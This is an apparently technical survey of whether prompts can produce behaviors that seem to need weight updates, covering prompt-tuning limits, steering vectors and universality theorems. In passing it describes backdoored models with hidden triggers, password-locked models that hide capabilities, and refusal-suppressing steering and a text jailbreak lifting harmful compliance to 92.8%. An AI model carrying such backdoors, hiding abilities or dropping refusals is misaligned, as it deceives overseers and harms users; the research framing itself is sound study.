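# Behaviors that seem to need weight updates: backdoors, out-of-context reasoning and trained defaults

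## Prompts, weight updates and what it means for a prompt to reach a behavior

A large language model is a program that continues text, one small piece at a time. How it continues depends on the text it receives and on its weights, the numbers that training sets and that stay fixed while people use the model. Developers can therefore change a model's behavior in two ways. They can make a weight update, which is any change to those numbers, usually by fine-tuning (training an already trained model further on a chosen dataset), though they can also edit the weights directly. Or they can leave the weights alone and write a prompt, text that comes before the user's query. The part of the prompt that the model's deployer writes is the system prompt. Researchers call it in-context learning when a model picks up a task or a fact from its prompt without a change to its weights.

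Anyone can write a prompt with little effort, but some behaviors look as if only a weight update could produce them. People disagree about whether these behaviors mark a real limit on prompting, partly because "can a prompt do this?" combines several questions.

### How a transformer turns text into an answer

Most language models today are transformers. A transformer splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a list of numbers, a vector, for each one. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In the attention step of a layer, each position draws in information from the positions before it: the model scores how well each earlier token matches the current one and blends their vectors in proportion. In the feedforward step, a small network transforms the vector at each position separately. With h for the vectors, the formula for layer i in Yu, Liu and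 colleagues (2026), in *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt*, is

hᵢ = hᵢ₋₁ + ATTᵢ(hᵢ₋₁) + FNNᵢ(hᵢ₋₁ + ATTᵢ(hᵢ₋₁))

where ATT stands for attention and FNN for the feedforward network. The plus signs mean that each step adds something to the running vectors instead of replacing them. After the last layer, one more matrix turns the vector at the final position into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a function called softmax converts the scores into probabilities. The model draws a token, appends it to the text and runs again until it draws a token that means "stop".

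Every stage of this process uses weights, including the table of token vectors, the matrices inside attention and the feedforward networks, and the output matrix. The prompt's tokens become vectors, which affect the answer only through what later positions draw from them by attention. Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023) point out in *What's the Magic Word?* that attention is the only component of a layer where token positions exchange significant information. An instruction to answer in German works through the information that later positions take from those few words. Fine-tuning, by contrast, changes the matrices that process every token in any text.

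We can write the model as a function f with weights θ, the query as x and the prompt as p. Prompting then gives f_θ(p + x), where the plus sign joins two pieces of text, and training gives f_θ'(x), where θ' stands for the changed weights. Deployed products normally combine the two, as f_θ'(p + x). The change from θ to θ' can be small. LoRA, a common and efficient form of fine-tuning, trains a small low-rank matrix to add to each chosen weight matrix. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, a rank-64 addition takes about half a million numbers instead of nearly 17 million.

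### Three behaviors that seem to need training

A backdoor is a trained rule that makes a model act differently when a particular trigger appears in its input. For example, a coding assistant might write sound code but leave out the password check whenever the file mentions "Project Heron". A conversation without the trigger shows no sign of the rule.

Out-of-context reasoning means reaching a conclusion through reasoning whose steps, and often whose premises, are absent from the context window, the text that the model can process at once. *Out-of-Context Reasoning in LLMs* (Evans, 2026) gives the example of a model that immediately names the winner of the Nobel Prize in Literature for the year Taylor Swift was born, without writing out any steps. In an invented example, a developer trains a model on hundreds of generated news items in which the bridge at Altmoor has closed. Implanting a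 belief by training on many documents that treat it as true is called synthetic document fine-tuning. When a user later asks for a delivery route, the model gives one that avoids the bridge, although nobody in the conversation has mentioned it.

A default is what a model does when nothing in the conversation tells it to do otherwise, such as giving temperatures in Celsius when the user has named no scale. Defaults may be easy to override. OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), a public document on how its models should behave, includes a class of guidelines that context can override implicitly. For example, a user who asks for a realistic pirate lifts the guideline against swearing.

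All three behaviors seem to come from the weights because they appear when nothing in the visible text would account for them. Different visible text might still have produced them.

### What "can a prompt do this?" may mean

Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023), in *Taken out of context*, invented a chatbot called Pangolin that answers every question in German. Suppose two teams build it from the same model. One team fine-tunes the model on a few thousand English questions with German answers and uses no system prompt. The other leaves the weights unchanged and writes "Always answer in German" in the system prompt. When a user asks about the weather in English, both versions reply in German.

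The prompt has matched the training on that single query, but this is a weak result. Bhargava and colleagues count an output as reachable from a given text if some prompt makes the model produce it, and the prompt may differ from one text to the next. In their tests on Falcon-7b, Llama-7b and Falcon-40b, prompts of at most ten tokens could make the model produce the actual next word of a passage at least 97% of the time. Prompts of four tokens or fewer sometimes made one of the least likely words the most likely. A prompt for the weather question could simply contain the German sentence to be repeated, but it would then be useless for a question about trains.

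Yu and colleagues define a task as a finite set of query-answer pairs and require one prompt to work for all of them. This is much stricter than allowing a different prompt for each query. Pangolin's system prompt meets the requirement easily because its instruction does not depend on the question. The requirement is harder to meet for a bot that must give each of 10,000 customers an arbitrary account code, because one prompt has to specify all the codes. Unless qualified, "reach" has this stricter sense here. A prompt reaches a behavior if the unchanged model, given that prompt, shows the behavior on all the queries in question.

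A default seems to demand something stronger again, namely that the behavior hold in every conversation. Delete the system prompt and the prompted Pangolin goes back to English. No prompt can alter that, because without a prompt the formula is just f_θ(x) and θ has not changed. But this is true by definition and has no bearing on reach. It is more informative to set a trained default and a prompt against each other, as Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, did with harmful requests on Qwen3-4B, a small open model:

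| Model | System prompt | Harmful requests accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Original | None | 0% |
| Original | Instruction to refuse | 0% |
| Original | Instruction to accept | 76.1% |
| Fine-tuned to accept | None | 100% |
| Fine-tuned to accept | Instruction to refuse | 26.2% |
| Fine-tuned to accept | Instruction to accept | 100% |

The prompts shifted the model's behavior substantially in both directions but did not completely remove the default in either. These figures come from one wording of each instruction, so 76.1% is a lower bound on what prompting could achieve with the original model.

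Defaults can also spread beyond the conditions in which they were trained. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how its models acquired a habit of mentioning goblins. The company had rewarded creature metaphors only under the system prompt for a "Nerdy" personality, yet during training the mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in samples without that prompt as in samples with it. An instruction in the prompt was later enough to reduce this trained habit in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool.

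Whether the two Pangolins do the same thing also depends on whether we compare only their outputs. Berglund and colleagues describe three ways a model could produce the same German reply. It could follow an instruction in the prompt, repeat a memorized training example, or combine two trained statements, that a company called Latent AI makes Pangolin and that Pangolin answers in German. We can't tell which it did from the reply alone. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, looked at internal states instead. They had Llama 3.3 70B play historical figures such as Darwin, and trained probes, simple classifiers that read the model's activations (its internal vectors), to tell true statements from false ones. Prompting changed the model's statements but had little effect on the probe scores, which run from 0 for false to 1 for true. Fine-tuning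 on 300 in-character answers per figure had a similar effect. The model gave the character's identity 98.4% of the time, but scores for false claims the figure would have believed rose by only 0.05. By contrast, in emergent misalignment, the broadly harmful behavior that follows fine-tuning on narrow harmful data, scores for falsehoods about historical evils rose by 0.28. Some weight updates therefore change internal states about as little as a prompt does, so the depth of change is a poor way to tell training from prompting.

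Requiring exactly equal internal states is too strict a test. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, studied steering vectors, which are fixed vectors that an experimenter adds to a model's activations to push its behavior in one direction. They proved that the resulting states almost surely match those of no prompt. A model with a limited context window has only finitely many possible prompts, so their states are scattered points in a continuous space, and shifting one of them by some vector practically never lands on another. But the proof builds on an earlier result that any two distinct prompts almost surely produce distinct states too, so even "Answer in German" and "Reply in German" would fail the same test against each other. The theorem does not establish how close a prompt can come to a steered state, and different states can still give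 the same answer.

Outputs, too, match only to some degree. Softmax never gives a token a probability of exactly zero, so even the fine-tuned Pangolin keeps a tiny chance of answering in English. Yu and colleagues accordingly work with a tolerance α. A prompt p solves a task of N pairs (xᵢ, yᵢ) if

−(1/N) Σ log P_θ(yᵢ | p + xᵢ) ≤ α

that is, if the average negative logarithm of the probability of the right answer is at most α. For a single pair, α = 0.1 means that the model gives the right answer with a probability of at least e^(−0.1), or about 90%. How much tolerance is reasonable depends on the purpose. In *Modeling Pathology-Like Behavioral Patterns in Language Models Through Behavioral Fine-Tuning* (2026), the model Qwen-2.5, under the instruction to "act paranoid", mixed the role with refusals and reminders that it was an AI, while fine-tuned versions gave paranoid readings without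 any such notes. A researcher who wants the disclaimers gone would call that prompt a failure. It was also a very short prompt.

A prompt that elicits a behavior may exist without anyone being able to find it. Yu and colleagues proved that deciding whether a suitable prompt of polynomially bounded length exists is NP-complete, even for a task with a single query and answer. Roughly, checking a proposed prompt is easy, but nobody knows a method that finds one quickly in every case. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) call a capability hidden from a person if some prompt elicits it but that person does not know which. They built models with hidden capabilities by training them to perform well when a password appears in the prompt and to imitate a weaker model otherwise. If Pangolin produced German only after a secret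 password, its maker could elicit German with one line of text, but an auditor might not be able to.

Greenblatt and colleagues also disregard prompts that supply the ability themselves. For example, asking a model to imitate a professional translator is a fair test of its French, but including a French-English dictionary in the prompt is not. Reach in the bare sense counts both prompts, so anyone who argues that prompts can do everything should say how much of the ability the prompt supplies.

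Finally, the answer may depend on what counts as a prompt. Anything a person can type is a hard prompt, made of real tokens. A soft prompt is made of vectors that don't have to match any token. Developers find these vectors with the same kind of optimization that trains weights, but keep the weights fixed. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows a finite number of ten-token hard prompts, 10⁵⁰, whereas soft prompts fill a continuous space. Dingler (2026), in *From Prompt Engineering to Programmatic Prompting*, classes soft prompts with model training, since nobody can read them and making them requires access to the model's internals. Proving that some soft prompt could make Pangolin speak German would not show that any sentence can. But if every soft prompt provably fails, so does every sentence, because a soft prompt can use the vectors of real tokens.

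### Three views of the limit

One view is that there are behaviors no prompt can elicit. Dingler describes prompting as a search within the fixed model's reachable set, and fine-tuning as a change to that set.

Others hold that anything done by changing the weights can also be done through context, and vice versa, because a prompt can act as a program that the model runs or as a temporary change to its weights.

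Training may also make a behavior persistent without expanding the set of behaviors that prompts can reach. Some prompt could already have produced the behavior in the original model, in which case the weight update only makes it appear without that prompt.

The first disagreement is over what the theorems establish. *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning* (2023) proves that even soft prompts fail on some datasets when the weights are fixed, and *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) proves a limit on how much new information a transformer can take from a tuned prompt of any length. In contrast, Qiu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Ask, and it shall be given*, constructed a single transformer that can compute any computable function when given the right prompt. They chose its weights for this purpose, let it write out intermediate steps and assumed exact arithmetic,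 so how far the result applies to ordinary trained models depends on how closely they resemble it.

In a second body of mathematical work, *Learning without training* (2025) and *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks* (Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues, 2025) show how to rewrite the effect of a prompt as a change of weights, though the change differs for every token the model generates. To show that prompts can replace training, one would need the reverse, a way to rewrite any given weight update as a prompt.

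The claim about persistence rests more on experiments. It fits context distillation best, in which a developer trains a model to produce, without a prompt, the outputs it gave with one. If the fine-tuned Pangolin had been trained on the prompted Pangolin's answers, then clearly a prompt could already make the model answer in German before the training. Backdoors and out-of-context reasoning are harder cases. A trained behavior that no prompt could get from the original model would refute the claim, but good prompts can be so hard to find that a failed search is only weak evidence that none exists.

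## The case that some behaviors lie beyond every prompt

Dingler describes prompting as only a search through the behaviors a fixed model can already reach. If that is right, training may produce behaviors that no prompt could have produced before, because it changes which behaviors the model can reach. When a team keeps failing to prompt a behavior, there may be no prompt that would produce it, however good the team's prompt writers are.

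### Counting prompts and answers

The simplest argument for this view is that there are more possible behaviors than prompts of a given length. Suppose a model has a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and answers 1,000 fixed queries with one token each. There are 50,000¹⁰⁰⁰ ways to assign answers to the queries but only 50,000¹⁰⁰ prompts of 100 tokens. If the model always gives its most probable token, each prompt produces exactly one assignment. Therefore, at most one assignment in 50,000⁹⁰⁰, a number with more than 4,200 digits, can be produced by a prompt of that length. The argument doesn't depend on the model's design or training, so it holds even for a model built to be as promptable as possible.

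The result still holds if we allow for chance and error. Yu and colleagues proved a version for a single query with a long answer. The probabilities of all possible answers sum to one, so each prompt can make only a few of them likely. If prompts grow more slowly than answers (say, 100 tokens for an answer of 10,000), there are soon too few prompts to cover every answer, and every transformer has some answer that no such prompt makes likely.

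One reply is that a longer prompt would work. A list of 1,000 queries with their answers takes a few thousand tokens, and a model that can look up entries in it will reproduce any assignment of answers to those queries.

Another reply is that weights are finite too. A model that stores eight billion weights in 16 bits each holds 128 billion bits. A token from a vocabulary of 50,000 carries about 15.6 bits, so once there are more than about 8.2 billion queries, no setting of the weights can produce some of the possible assignments of one token to each query. A LoRA update of half a million 16-bit numbers has about as many possible values as a prompt of just over half a million tokens. The same limit applies to anything that carries a finite number of bits, and a long prompt can carry more bits than a small weight update.

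The count also has little bearing on the behaviors that people usually care about. Almost all of the 50,000¹⁰⁰⁰ assignments are patternless tables, like a list of arbitrary account codes. The instruction "Always answer in German" specifies how to respond to countless queries in four words, and the rule for a backdoor can be nearly as short.

The simple count does not cover soft prompts, because a vector can take infinitely many values. *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* instead counts distinguishable prompts. The proof assumes that token vectors have a limited length and that the model is Lipschitz, which means that a change in the prompt changes the output by at most a fixed multiple of that change. Prompts that are very close together then give nearly the same answers, so a finite grid of prompts can stand in for all of them. The size of the grid grows exponentially with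 the number of vectors in the prompt, while the number of clearly different answer sets grows exponentially with the number of queries. Once the queries outnumber the prompt vectors by a certain factor, the share of answer sets that any prompt can approximate shrinks exponentially. The number of query-answer pairs that a prompt can carry therefore grows at most in proportion to its length, which is the rate that a plain list of the pairs already achieves.

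The same work proves a cap that holds for prompts of any length. Attention blends tokens in proportion to their weights, so the proof treats a very long prompt as a distribution of vectors. Only a limited number of distributions can be told apart at a given precision, so beyond some point extra tokens add nothing new. But the cap begins to exclude answer sets only when the number of pairs exceeds roughly (2Lr)^d, where d is the number of entries in each token vector. For BERT-base, a small older model with d = 768, this would be about 10²³¹ pairs even if 2Lr were only 2.

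In practice, adding length stops helping much sooner. *Prefix-Tuning* (2021) introduced a method related to soft prompts, which places trainable vectors in front of the input at every attention layer, not just at the bottom. Performance improved up to about 200 vectors for summarization and 10 for turning tables into text, then fell slightly. A cap of 10²³¹ can't explain a plateau at 10, so something else must cause it.

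### What a prompt can do in a single attention layer

A small task that no prompt of any length could make a model perform would answer the suggestion to try a longer prompt. Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023), in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, identified a restriction in the attention step that makes such tasks possible.

Attention turns the score sⱼ of each earlier token into a weight:

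weight of token j = exp(sⱼ) / Σₖ exp(sₖ)

A prefix adds new terms to the sum in the denominator and leaves the scores of the query's own tokens alone. Their weights all shrink by the same factor. For example, suppose that three query tokens have weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and that a prefix then takes half of the attention. The weights become 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05, still in the ratio 6 : 3 : 1. If α is the share of attention that the prefix takes, the result is

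output with prefix = (1 − α) × output without prefix + contribution of the prefix

A prefix can reduce what the layer takes from the query and add a bias, but it cannot make the layer attend mainly to the third token instead of the first. Fine-tuning can, because it changes the matrices that produce the attention scores. Petrov and colleagues conclude that soft prompts and prefixes are strictly less expressive than full fine-tuning, even with the same number of trainable parameters.

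*Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning* uses a similar decomposition to construct a task with just two examples that no prompt can solve. Both queries have two tokens and end in the same one, as "Paris?" and "Rome?" might. Call the shared last token x₀ and the two queries X₁ and X₂. With a prompt P in front, attention at the last position gives

Att(x₀, [P, Xᵢ]) = λᵢ Att(x₀, Xᵢ) + μᵢ Att(x₀, P)

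where λᵢ and μᵢ are positive numbers. The vector Att(x₀, P) is the same for both queries, since it depends only on the prompt and the shared token. Now let tᵢ be the attention output that the feedforward step would turn into the right answer for query i. To get there, the prompt's vector must equal tᵢ minus some positive multiple of Att(x₀, Xᵢ), up to scaling. This confines it to a cone, a wedge of directions between tᵢ and −Att(x₀, Xᵢ). Each query has its own cone, and the proof chooses the examples so that the two cones do not meet. A longer prompt is no help because it still supplies only one vector.

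Changing the feedforward weights solves the task easily, because the feedforward layer receives a different vector for each query and can map each one to any output. Experiments with ten-dimensional tokens and three such datasets agreed with the theory. Lengthening the soft prompt stopped reducing the error after a certain point, while fine-tuning the feedforward layer brought it almost to zero and a rank-2 LoRA brought it below 10⁻¹⁰.

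The theorem assumes a single layer, attention matrices of full rank and a feedforward step that maps few inputs to the same output. Full rank is a strong assumption, since the value matrix of each attention head in BERT-base has rank 64 out of 768. The newer proof in *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* drops this assumption. It allows several heads, provided that the dimension d exceeds h² + 2h for h heads. BERT-base meets this condition, since its dimension is 768 and the bound for its 12 heads is 168. The proof also covers answers that need to be only approximately right, but it still assumes a single layer.

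*Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning* gives a weaker result for several layers. If the attention and feedforward parts of every layer are both contractions (loosely, they bring different inputs closer together), adding each part's result to the running vectors never merges two different inputs. The network is then invertible, so no prompt can make two inputs produce exactly the same output vectors. Language models seldom need identical output vectors, because a model can answer "yes" to two questions from different final vectors as long as "yes" gets the highest score from both. The contraction condition also restricts how large the prompt's vectors may be, and when the researchers tuned a soft prompt for LLaMA 7B, its vectors kept growing until the training loss levelled off.

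### Whether the attention limit explains poor results in deep models

The 6 : 3 : 1 ratio holds only if the vectors entering the layer stay the same, as they do in the first layer. By the second layer, the vectors for the query's tokens include the bias that the prefix added in the first, so their scores can change, which can change the ratios.

In *PrefixMemory-Tuning*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue on these grounds that the restriction does not explain why prefix-tuning does badly on modern models. They trained a prefix for LLaMA2-7B-Chat and plotted the attention among the real tokens in the last layer, leaving out the prefix and rescaling the rest. The pattern differed considerably from the original model's. This evidence is thin because they plotted only one example from each of two datasets. They also measured how similar the internal vectors of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct remained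 to the original ones, on a scale where 1 means unchanged. LoRA scored 0.998, while prefixes of 16, 32 and 64 vectors scored 0.88, 0.82 and 0.80. The prefixes changed the model's internal states more than LoRA did, yet performed worse. The table gives accuracies in percent after training on one example per class.

| Task | LLaMA2-7B, LoRA | LLaMA2-7B, prefix | Qwen2.5-3B, LoRA | Qwen2.5-3B, prefix |
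|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotions, 28 classes | 36.2 | 5.6 | 26.8 | 21.2 |
| Encyclopedia topics, 14 classes | 90.1 | 61.3 | 89.5 | 82.0 |
| Date questions, 6 classes | 67.4 | 21.3 | 61.4 | 52.0 |

Wang and colleagues blame the factor α instead. A prefix that is long compared with the input takes most of the attention, and the model loses information about the user's request. When the input is long, the prefix has hardly any effect. They therefore move the prefix out of the attention formula and replace it with a trained matrix. This raised accuracy above LoRA's in all six cases. However, it changes two things at once, because the matrix is also more expressive than a prefix. The matrix is a set of new weights, so its success is weak evidence about what prompts can do.

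The two accounts are mathematically compatible. Petrov and colleagues are right about a single layer, and the dispute is over why prefixes score low in deep models. Whatever the cause, those scores are weak evidence about what a prefix can make a model do. All methods in the table were trained for the same 4,000 steps on very few examples, so a better prefix may exist that this training did not find.

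### Prompts that are too short or too long

Yu and colleagues proved theorems resembling this tradeoff for hard prompts, and theirs hold for transformers of any depth. The theorems rest on dilution, in which one stretch of text's share of attention falls toward zero as another stretch becomes much longer. This happens because attention scores in a transformer with fixed weights are bounded, so no token can outweigh another by more than a fixed factor.

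If a prompt's length grows more slowly than the answer's, its influence on the next token fades as the answer gets longer, and for long enough answers the average loss per token is almost the same with the prompt as without it. A four-word instruction can still turn a whole essay into German, because the theorem compares predictions with and without the prompt given the same answer so far. Once the answer contains several German sentences, a model without the instruction would also continue in German, so the prompt only had to influence the beginning. Short prompts fail at long tasks in which the later tokens keep depending on information that neither the query nor the answer so far supplies.

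When a prompt is very long, the query has little effect on the model's answer. Consider two queries with the same number of tokens and the same last token, and an answer longer than either. If the prompt is long enough compared with the answer, and it leads the model to give that answer to one query, the model will give the same answer to the other with nearly the same probability. For N such queries with N different answers, the average loss can't fall noticeably below ln N. With 1,000 queries this is about 6.9, the loss of a model that ignores the query and spreads its probability evenly over the 1,000 answers. Yu and colleagues conclude that hard prompts have no scaling law, whereas training with more data and parameters keeps improving results.

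Their incompleteness theorem goes further by showing that, for some set of queries and some tolerance, no transformer can produce every possible set of answers from prompts of polynomial length (at most c·Lᵈ tokens for answers of up to L tokens, whatever c and d are). The proof finds two queries for which the model's outputs become more and more alike as the prompt lengthens. Shorter prompts don't help because the count shows that most long answers have no short prompt, and the long prompts that could specify them leave too little difference between the outputs for the two queries. Listing the answers in the prompt doesn't help either, because such a list is a prompt of polynomial length. The theorem doesn't apply when the answers have a maximum length, and for that case the researchers construct a transformer that a prompt can steer to any set of answers. Universality proofs for prompts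 do not conflict with the theorem, since they use soft prompts or purpose-built models.

The limits apply as lengths grow without bound, and the theorems do not give the length at which they would affect an existing model, which could be very large. A token receives as much attention as a million others combined if its score exceeds each of theirs by ln(1,000,000), or about 13.8. A model with attention this sharp could still pick out a short query after a million tokens of prompt. Keeping the prompt's length proportional to the answer's can also avoid both problems, though Yu and colleagues prove this only for specially constructed transformers.

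### Prompts as evidence about the task

Another argument for this view depends on what a model has learned and applies to any architecture. In *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, Genewein, Li and colleagues (2025) describe a well-trained model as a Bayesian predictor. Training has exposed it to many tasks, and it uses the text so far as evidence about which one it is facing. A prompt is extra evidence, which can make a particular task highly probable but cannot add a task that had zero probability from the start.

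Their main example trains small networks on sequences of coin flips, where each coin's chance of heads is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1. After h heads and t tails, the ideal forecast for the next flip is (h + 1)/(h + t + 2). Suppose we want the network to predict a coin that lands heads 20% of the time. A prompt of one head and seven tails gives a forecast of exactly 20%, but another head raises it to 27%. After a prompt of 200 heads and 800 tails, the forecast is 20.1%, and another head barely changes it. A long enough prompt can therefore make the network a nearly perfect predictor of this coin.

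Now suppose the coin has either a 20% or an 80% chance of heads, with both equally likely. The ideal predictor starts at 50% and quickly settles on one of the two values. After eight heads in ten flips, it forecasts almost exactly 80%. The unprompted network would forecast 75%, because it still assigns probability to every other possible bias. After the same ten flips, it would forecast 21% if first prompted with 200 heads and 800 tails, and 50% if first prompted with 400 of each. Any sequence of flips concentrates the network's probability around a single value, but this task requires it to be concentrated around two. Genewein and colleagues found that even soft prompts could not adapt the network optimally to the two-coin task, but weight tuning could.

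This is an example of a simple behavior that training can produce and prompting can't, and it needs no table of arbitrary answers. But the network's vocabulary has only two symbols, so nobody can tell it "this is one of two coins". A language model can read that sentence and has learned from many texts about probability. The theory rules out prompting only for tasks that are substantially new to the model, and Genewein and colleagues point out that it is hard to say what counts as new for a frontier model because nobody knows its exact training distribution. They cite Petrov and colleagues' finding that prefix-tuning can bring out skills already present in a pretrained model but cannot teach new ones.

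Soft prompts also did more than the Bayesian account predicts. On the single-coin task, a soft prompt of six vectors beat every six-token hard prompt. Soft prompts could also make untrained transformers predict well, although an untrained network has learned no tasks to select from. The vectors apparently use the network's circuitry in ways that real tokens cannot.

### Steered activations that match no prompt

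The broadest negative result is a theorem about internal states. Mishra and colleagues prove that steering almost surely produces activations that no prompt can produce. They argue that successful steering therefore does not imply that users could get the same behavior by writing text. The result also matters for training, since some fine-tuning acts much like adding a fixed vector.

The proof treats the squared distance between a steered state on one prompt and an ordinary state on another as a function of the model's weights. If the activation functions are smooth enough, as GELU is, this function is real-analytic, meaning that it equals its Taylor series near every point. Such a function is zero either everywhere or only on a set of measure zero, so finding one setting of the weights where the two states differ is enough to rule out the first case. The states then differ with probability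 one when the weights start at random, and earlier work had shown that a finite number of training steps preserves this kind of property.

The argument covers random steering vectors. It also covers the vectors researchers normally use, which are differences between the average activations on two contrasting sets of prompts, under mild assumptions such as that the prompts do not all have the same length. One can deliberately choose a vector that makes the states coincide at one position, but they will almost surely differ at the next.

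Mishra and colleagues also searched for matching prompts in three small open models, one each from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. They tested a steering vector that suppresses refusals and another that induces an "evil" persona, using ten prompts for each. They searched with SipIt, an algorithm that can recover a prompt from its activations by trying every token in the vocabulary at the first position, keeping the one that matches, and moving on to the next position. It recovered the original prompts from unsteered activations in all three models. With steered activations, it failed at the first token for every model and prompt. When the researchers made it accept the nearest token each time, it mostly returned the original prompt, to which the model gave its unsteered answer.

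SipIt searches only for prompts of the original length, so a second test added 1 to 64 worked examples of compliance before a request. With 32 to 64 examples, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct began to comply with requests it would otherwise refuse. Yet its activations were closest to the steered ones with no examples and moved further away as the number of examples grew. The prompt and the steering vector had similar effects on refusal but produced them through different internal states.

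The paper concludes in one caption that "steered model behavior is not exhibited by any real prompt". This does not follow if behavior means what the model writes. The states that real prompts produce are so sparse that almost any disturbance leads to a state none of them produces. A steering vector a billionth of the usual size would have no noticeable effect on the output, yet the theorem would still apply to it. Presumably a single tiny training step would also produce states that no prompt produces in the original model. Showing that no prompt produces a given state therefore does not tell us which behaviors are beyond every prompt.

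The proof also depends on exact arithmetic. Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct has activation vectors of 2,048 numbers. If each number takes 16 bits, a vector has 2³²⁷⁶⁸ possible values. With a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, prompts longer than roughly 1,930 tokens outnumber those values, so on a real computer some prompts must share a state at any given position. The sparseness of prompts alone therefore cannot rule out a match with a steered state. These shared states don't show that such a match exists, however, and the search results were similar on a version of the model with 4-bit weights.

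Continuous inputs can behave differently from real tokens. *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks* (2025) examines when a network is surjective, meaning that every possible output has some input that produces it. A network is surjective if each of its building blocks is, so the property can be proved one block at a time. It can't hold for all weights, since an attention layer whose value matrix is zero outputs only zeros. Where it does hold, continuous inputs can produce every output. The gaps that Mishra and colleagues describe come from the restriction to real tokens, and their theorem does not cover soft prompts. In a preliminary test, though, soft prefixes of 1 to 15 vectors also failed to reproduce the steered answers.

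A prompt may still be able to produce the same text. When they put a steered answer in the prompt and asked Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct to copy it, the model could do so word for word, but its activations still did not match the steered ones. Because the prompt supplies the whole answer, this result shows little about the model's abilities, but it proves that identical text does not require identical states.

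They also compared steering with a simple text-only attack on 572 harmful requests, counting a reply as compliant if it contained no stock phrase of refusal. Llama-3-8B-Instruct complied with 3.8% of the requests normally, 92.8% under the text attack and 99.0% under steering. A version with additional adversarial training complied with 0% under the text attack and 91.0% under steering. That version's compliance with harmful requests is a better candidate for a behavior beyond prompting than anything in the theorem, although the 0% comes from a single attack and another text might succeed.

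## The case that a prompt can make a model compute anything

A computer's processor can run a game or a payroll system without changing, because the program is data that the processor reads. The opposing view is that a transformer with fixed weights can work like the processor, with the prompt as its program. Any new behavior would then require only a suitable prompt, with no change to the weights.

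The prompt "If the digit is 1, answer 0. If the digit is 0, answer 1." works as a two-row lookup table for a single binary digit. Flipping every digit in a string of 20 would take a table with 2²⁰ rows, more than a million, but a program needs only the same two rules and an instruction to repeat them for each digit.

### A transformer that runs written programs

Qiu and colleagues proved that there is a single transformer of fixed size that can compute any computable function when given the right hard prompt for that function. A function is computable if some step-by-step procedure finds its value for every allowed input in finite time. The same prompt works for every input to the function, however long, so this is reach in the strict sense.

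The prompt encodes a program for a simple imaginary machine. The machine has two tapes, A and B, which are endless rows of cells containing 0 or 1, and a head that points to one cell on each tape. An instruction can move a head by one cell, write a 0 or a 1, jump to another instruction if the current cell has a certain value, or halt. Each digit of the input takes up two cells, a 1 to mark that a digit follows and then the digit itself, so 01 becomes 1011. Ten instructions are enough to flip every digit in a string of any length:

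| No. | Instruction for tape A | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | If the cell is 0, go to 9 | Stop at the end of the string |
| 1 | Move right | Go from the marker to the digit |
| 2 | If the cell is 1, go to 5 | Choose the rule |
| 3 | Write 1 | Rule for 0 |
| 4 | If the cell is 1, go to 6 | Skip the other rule |
| 5 | Write 0 | Rule for 1 |
| 6 | Move right | Go to the next marker |
| 7 | If the cell is 0, go to 0 | Repeat |
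| 8 | If the cell is 1, go to 0 | Repeat |
| 9 | Halt | Finish |

For the input 1, the machine carries out instructions 0, 1, 2, 5, 6, 7, 0 and 9 and leaves a 0. In Qiu and colleagues' encoding, the program is 46 tokens long and the vocabulary has 23 tokens. A jump three places forward is written as three plus signs, because a separate token for every distance would make the vocabulary infinite.

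The transformer generates the steps of the run one by one as a chain of thought. It has no tapes, so it works out the state of the machine from the steps so far. For example, the number of right moves minus the number of left moves gives the position of a head. Attention computes averages, not sums, so the construction uses a normalization step to remove the effect of sequence length. The transformer can then find an earlier point when a running total had its current value. The input also takes the form of steps, as if the machine had just written it on tape A and jumped back to instruction 0. After the program halts, the transformer writes out the answer.

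The model needs the intermediate steps. Qiu and colleagues cite an earlier proof that transformers without them cannot even determine whether a string has an odd number of 1s. To carry out a computation that takes t steps on an ordinary two-tape machine, the model only has to generate a number of tokens proportional to t.

The weights cannot store all the functions, since there are infinitely many, and a finite prompt cannot list the answers to infinitely many inputs. But the prompt does supply the whole algorithm, so Greenblatt and colleagues would probably class it with the French-English dictionary.

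In principle, the theorem even covers fine-tuned language models. Finding a model's most probable next token is a computation, so for any fine-tuned model, some prompt makes Qiu and colleagues' transformer imitate it, including its backdoors. But the prompt has to specify that model's weights. Each token comes from a vocabulary of 23 and carries only about 4.5 bits, so specifying most settings of eight billion 16-bit weights would take at least 28 billion tokens.

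### Soft prompts that hold a table or a network

Other theorems establish universal approximation for functions of numbers, using soft prompts. This means that for every function in some class and every margin of error, some soft prompt brings the fixed model's output within that margin of the function's value.

Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2024), in *Prompting a Pretrained Transformer Can Be a Universal Approximator*, proved that a prefix can make a single attention head approximate any continuous function. Petrov (2025), in the doctoral thesis *Universal In-context Approximation*, reconciles this with an earlier proof by the same three researchers that a prefix cannot change the ratios of attention among the query's own tokens. The thesis explains that the prefix leaves those ratios unchanged and relies on attention's own ability to approximate smooth functions. The prefix contributes a blend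 of its vectors in proportions that depend on the vector at the current position, so if that vector varies with the query, the contribution does too. The impossibility proof with two queries like "Paris?" and "Rome?" excludes this case by having both end in the same token. For functions that turn one sequence into another, the 2024 proof needs a transformer whose depth grows in proportion to the sequence's length.

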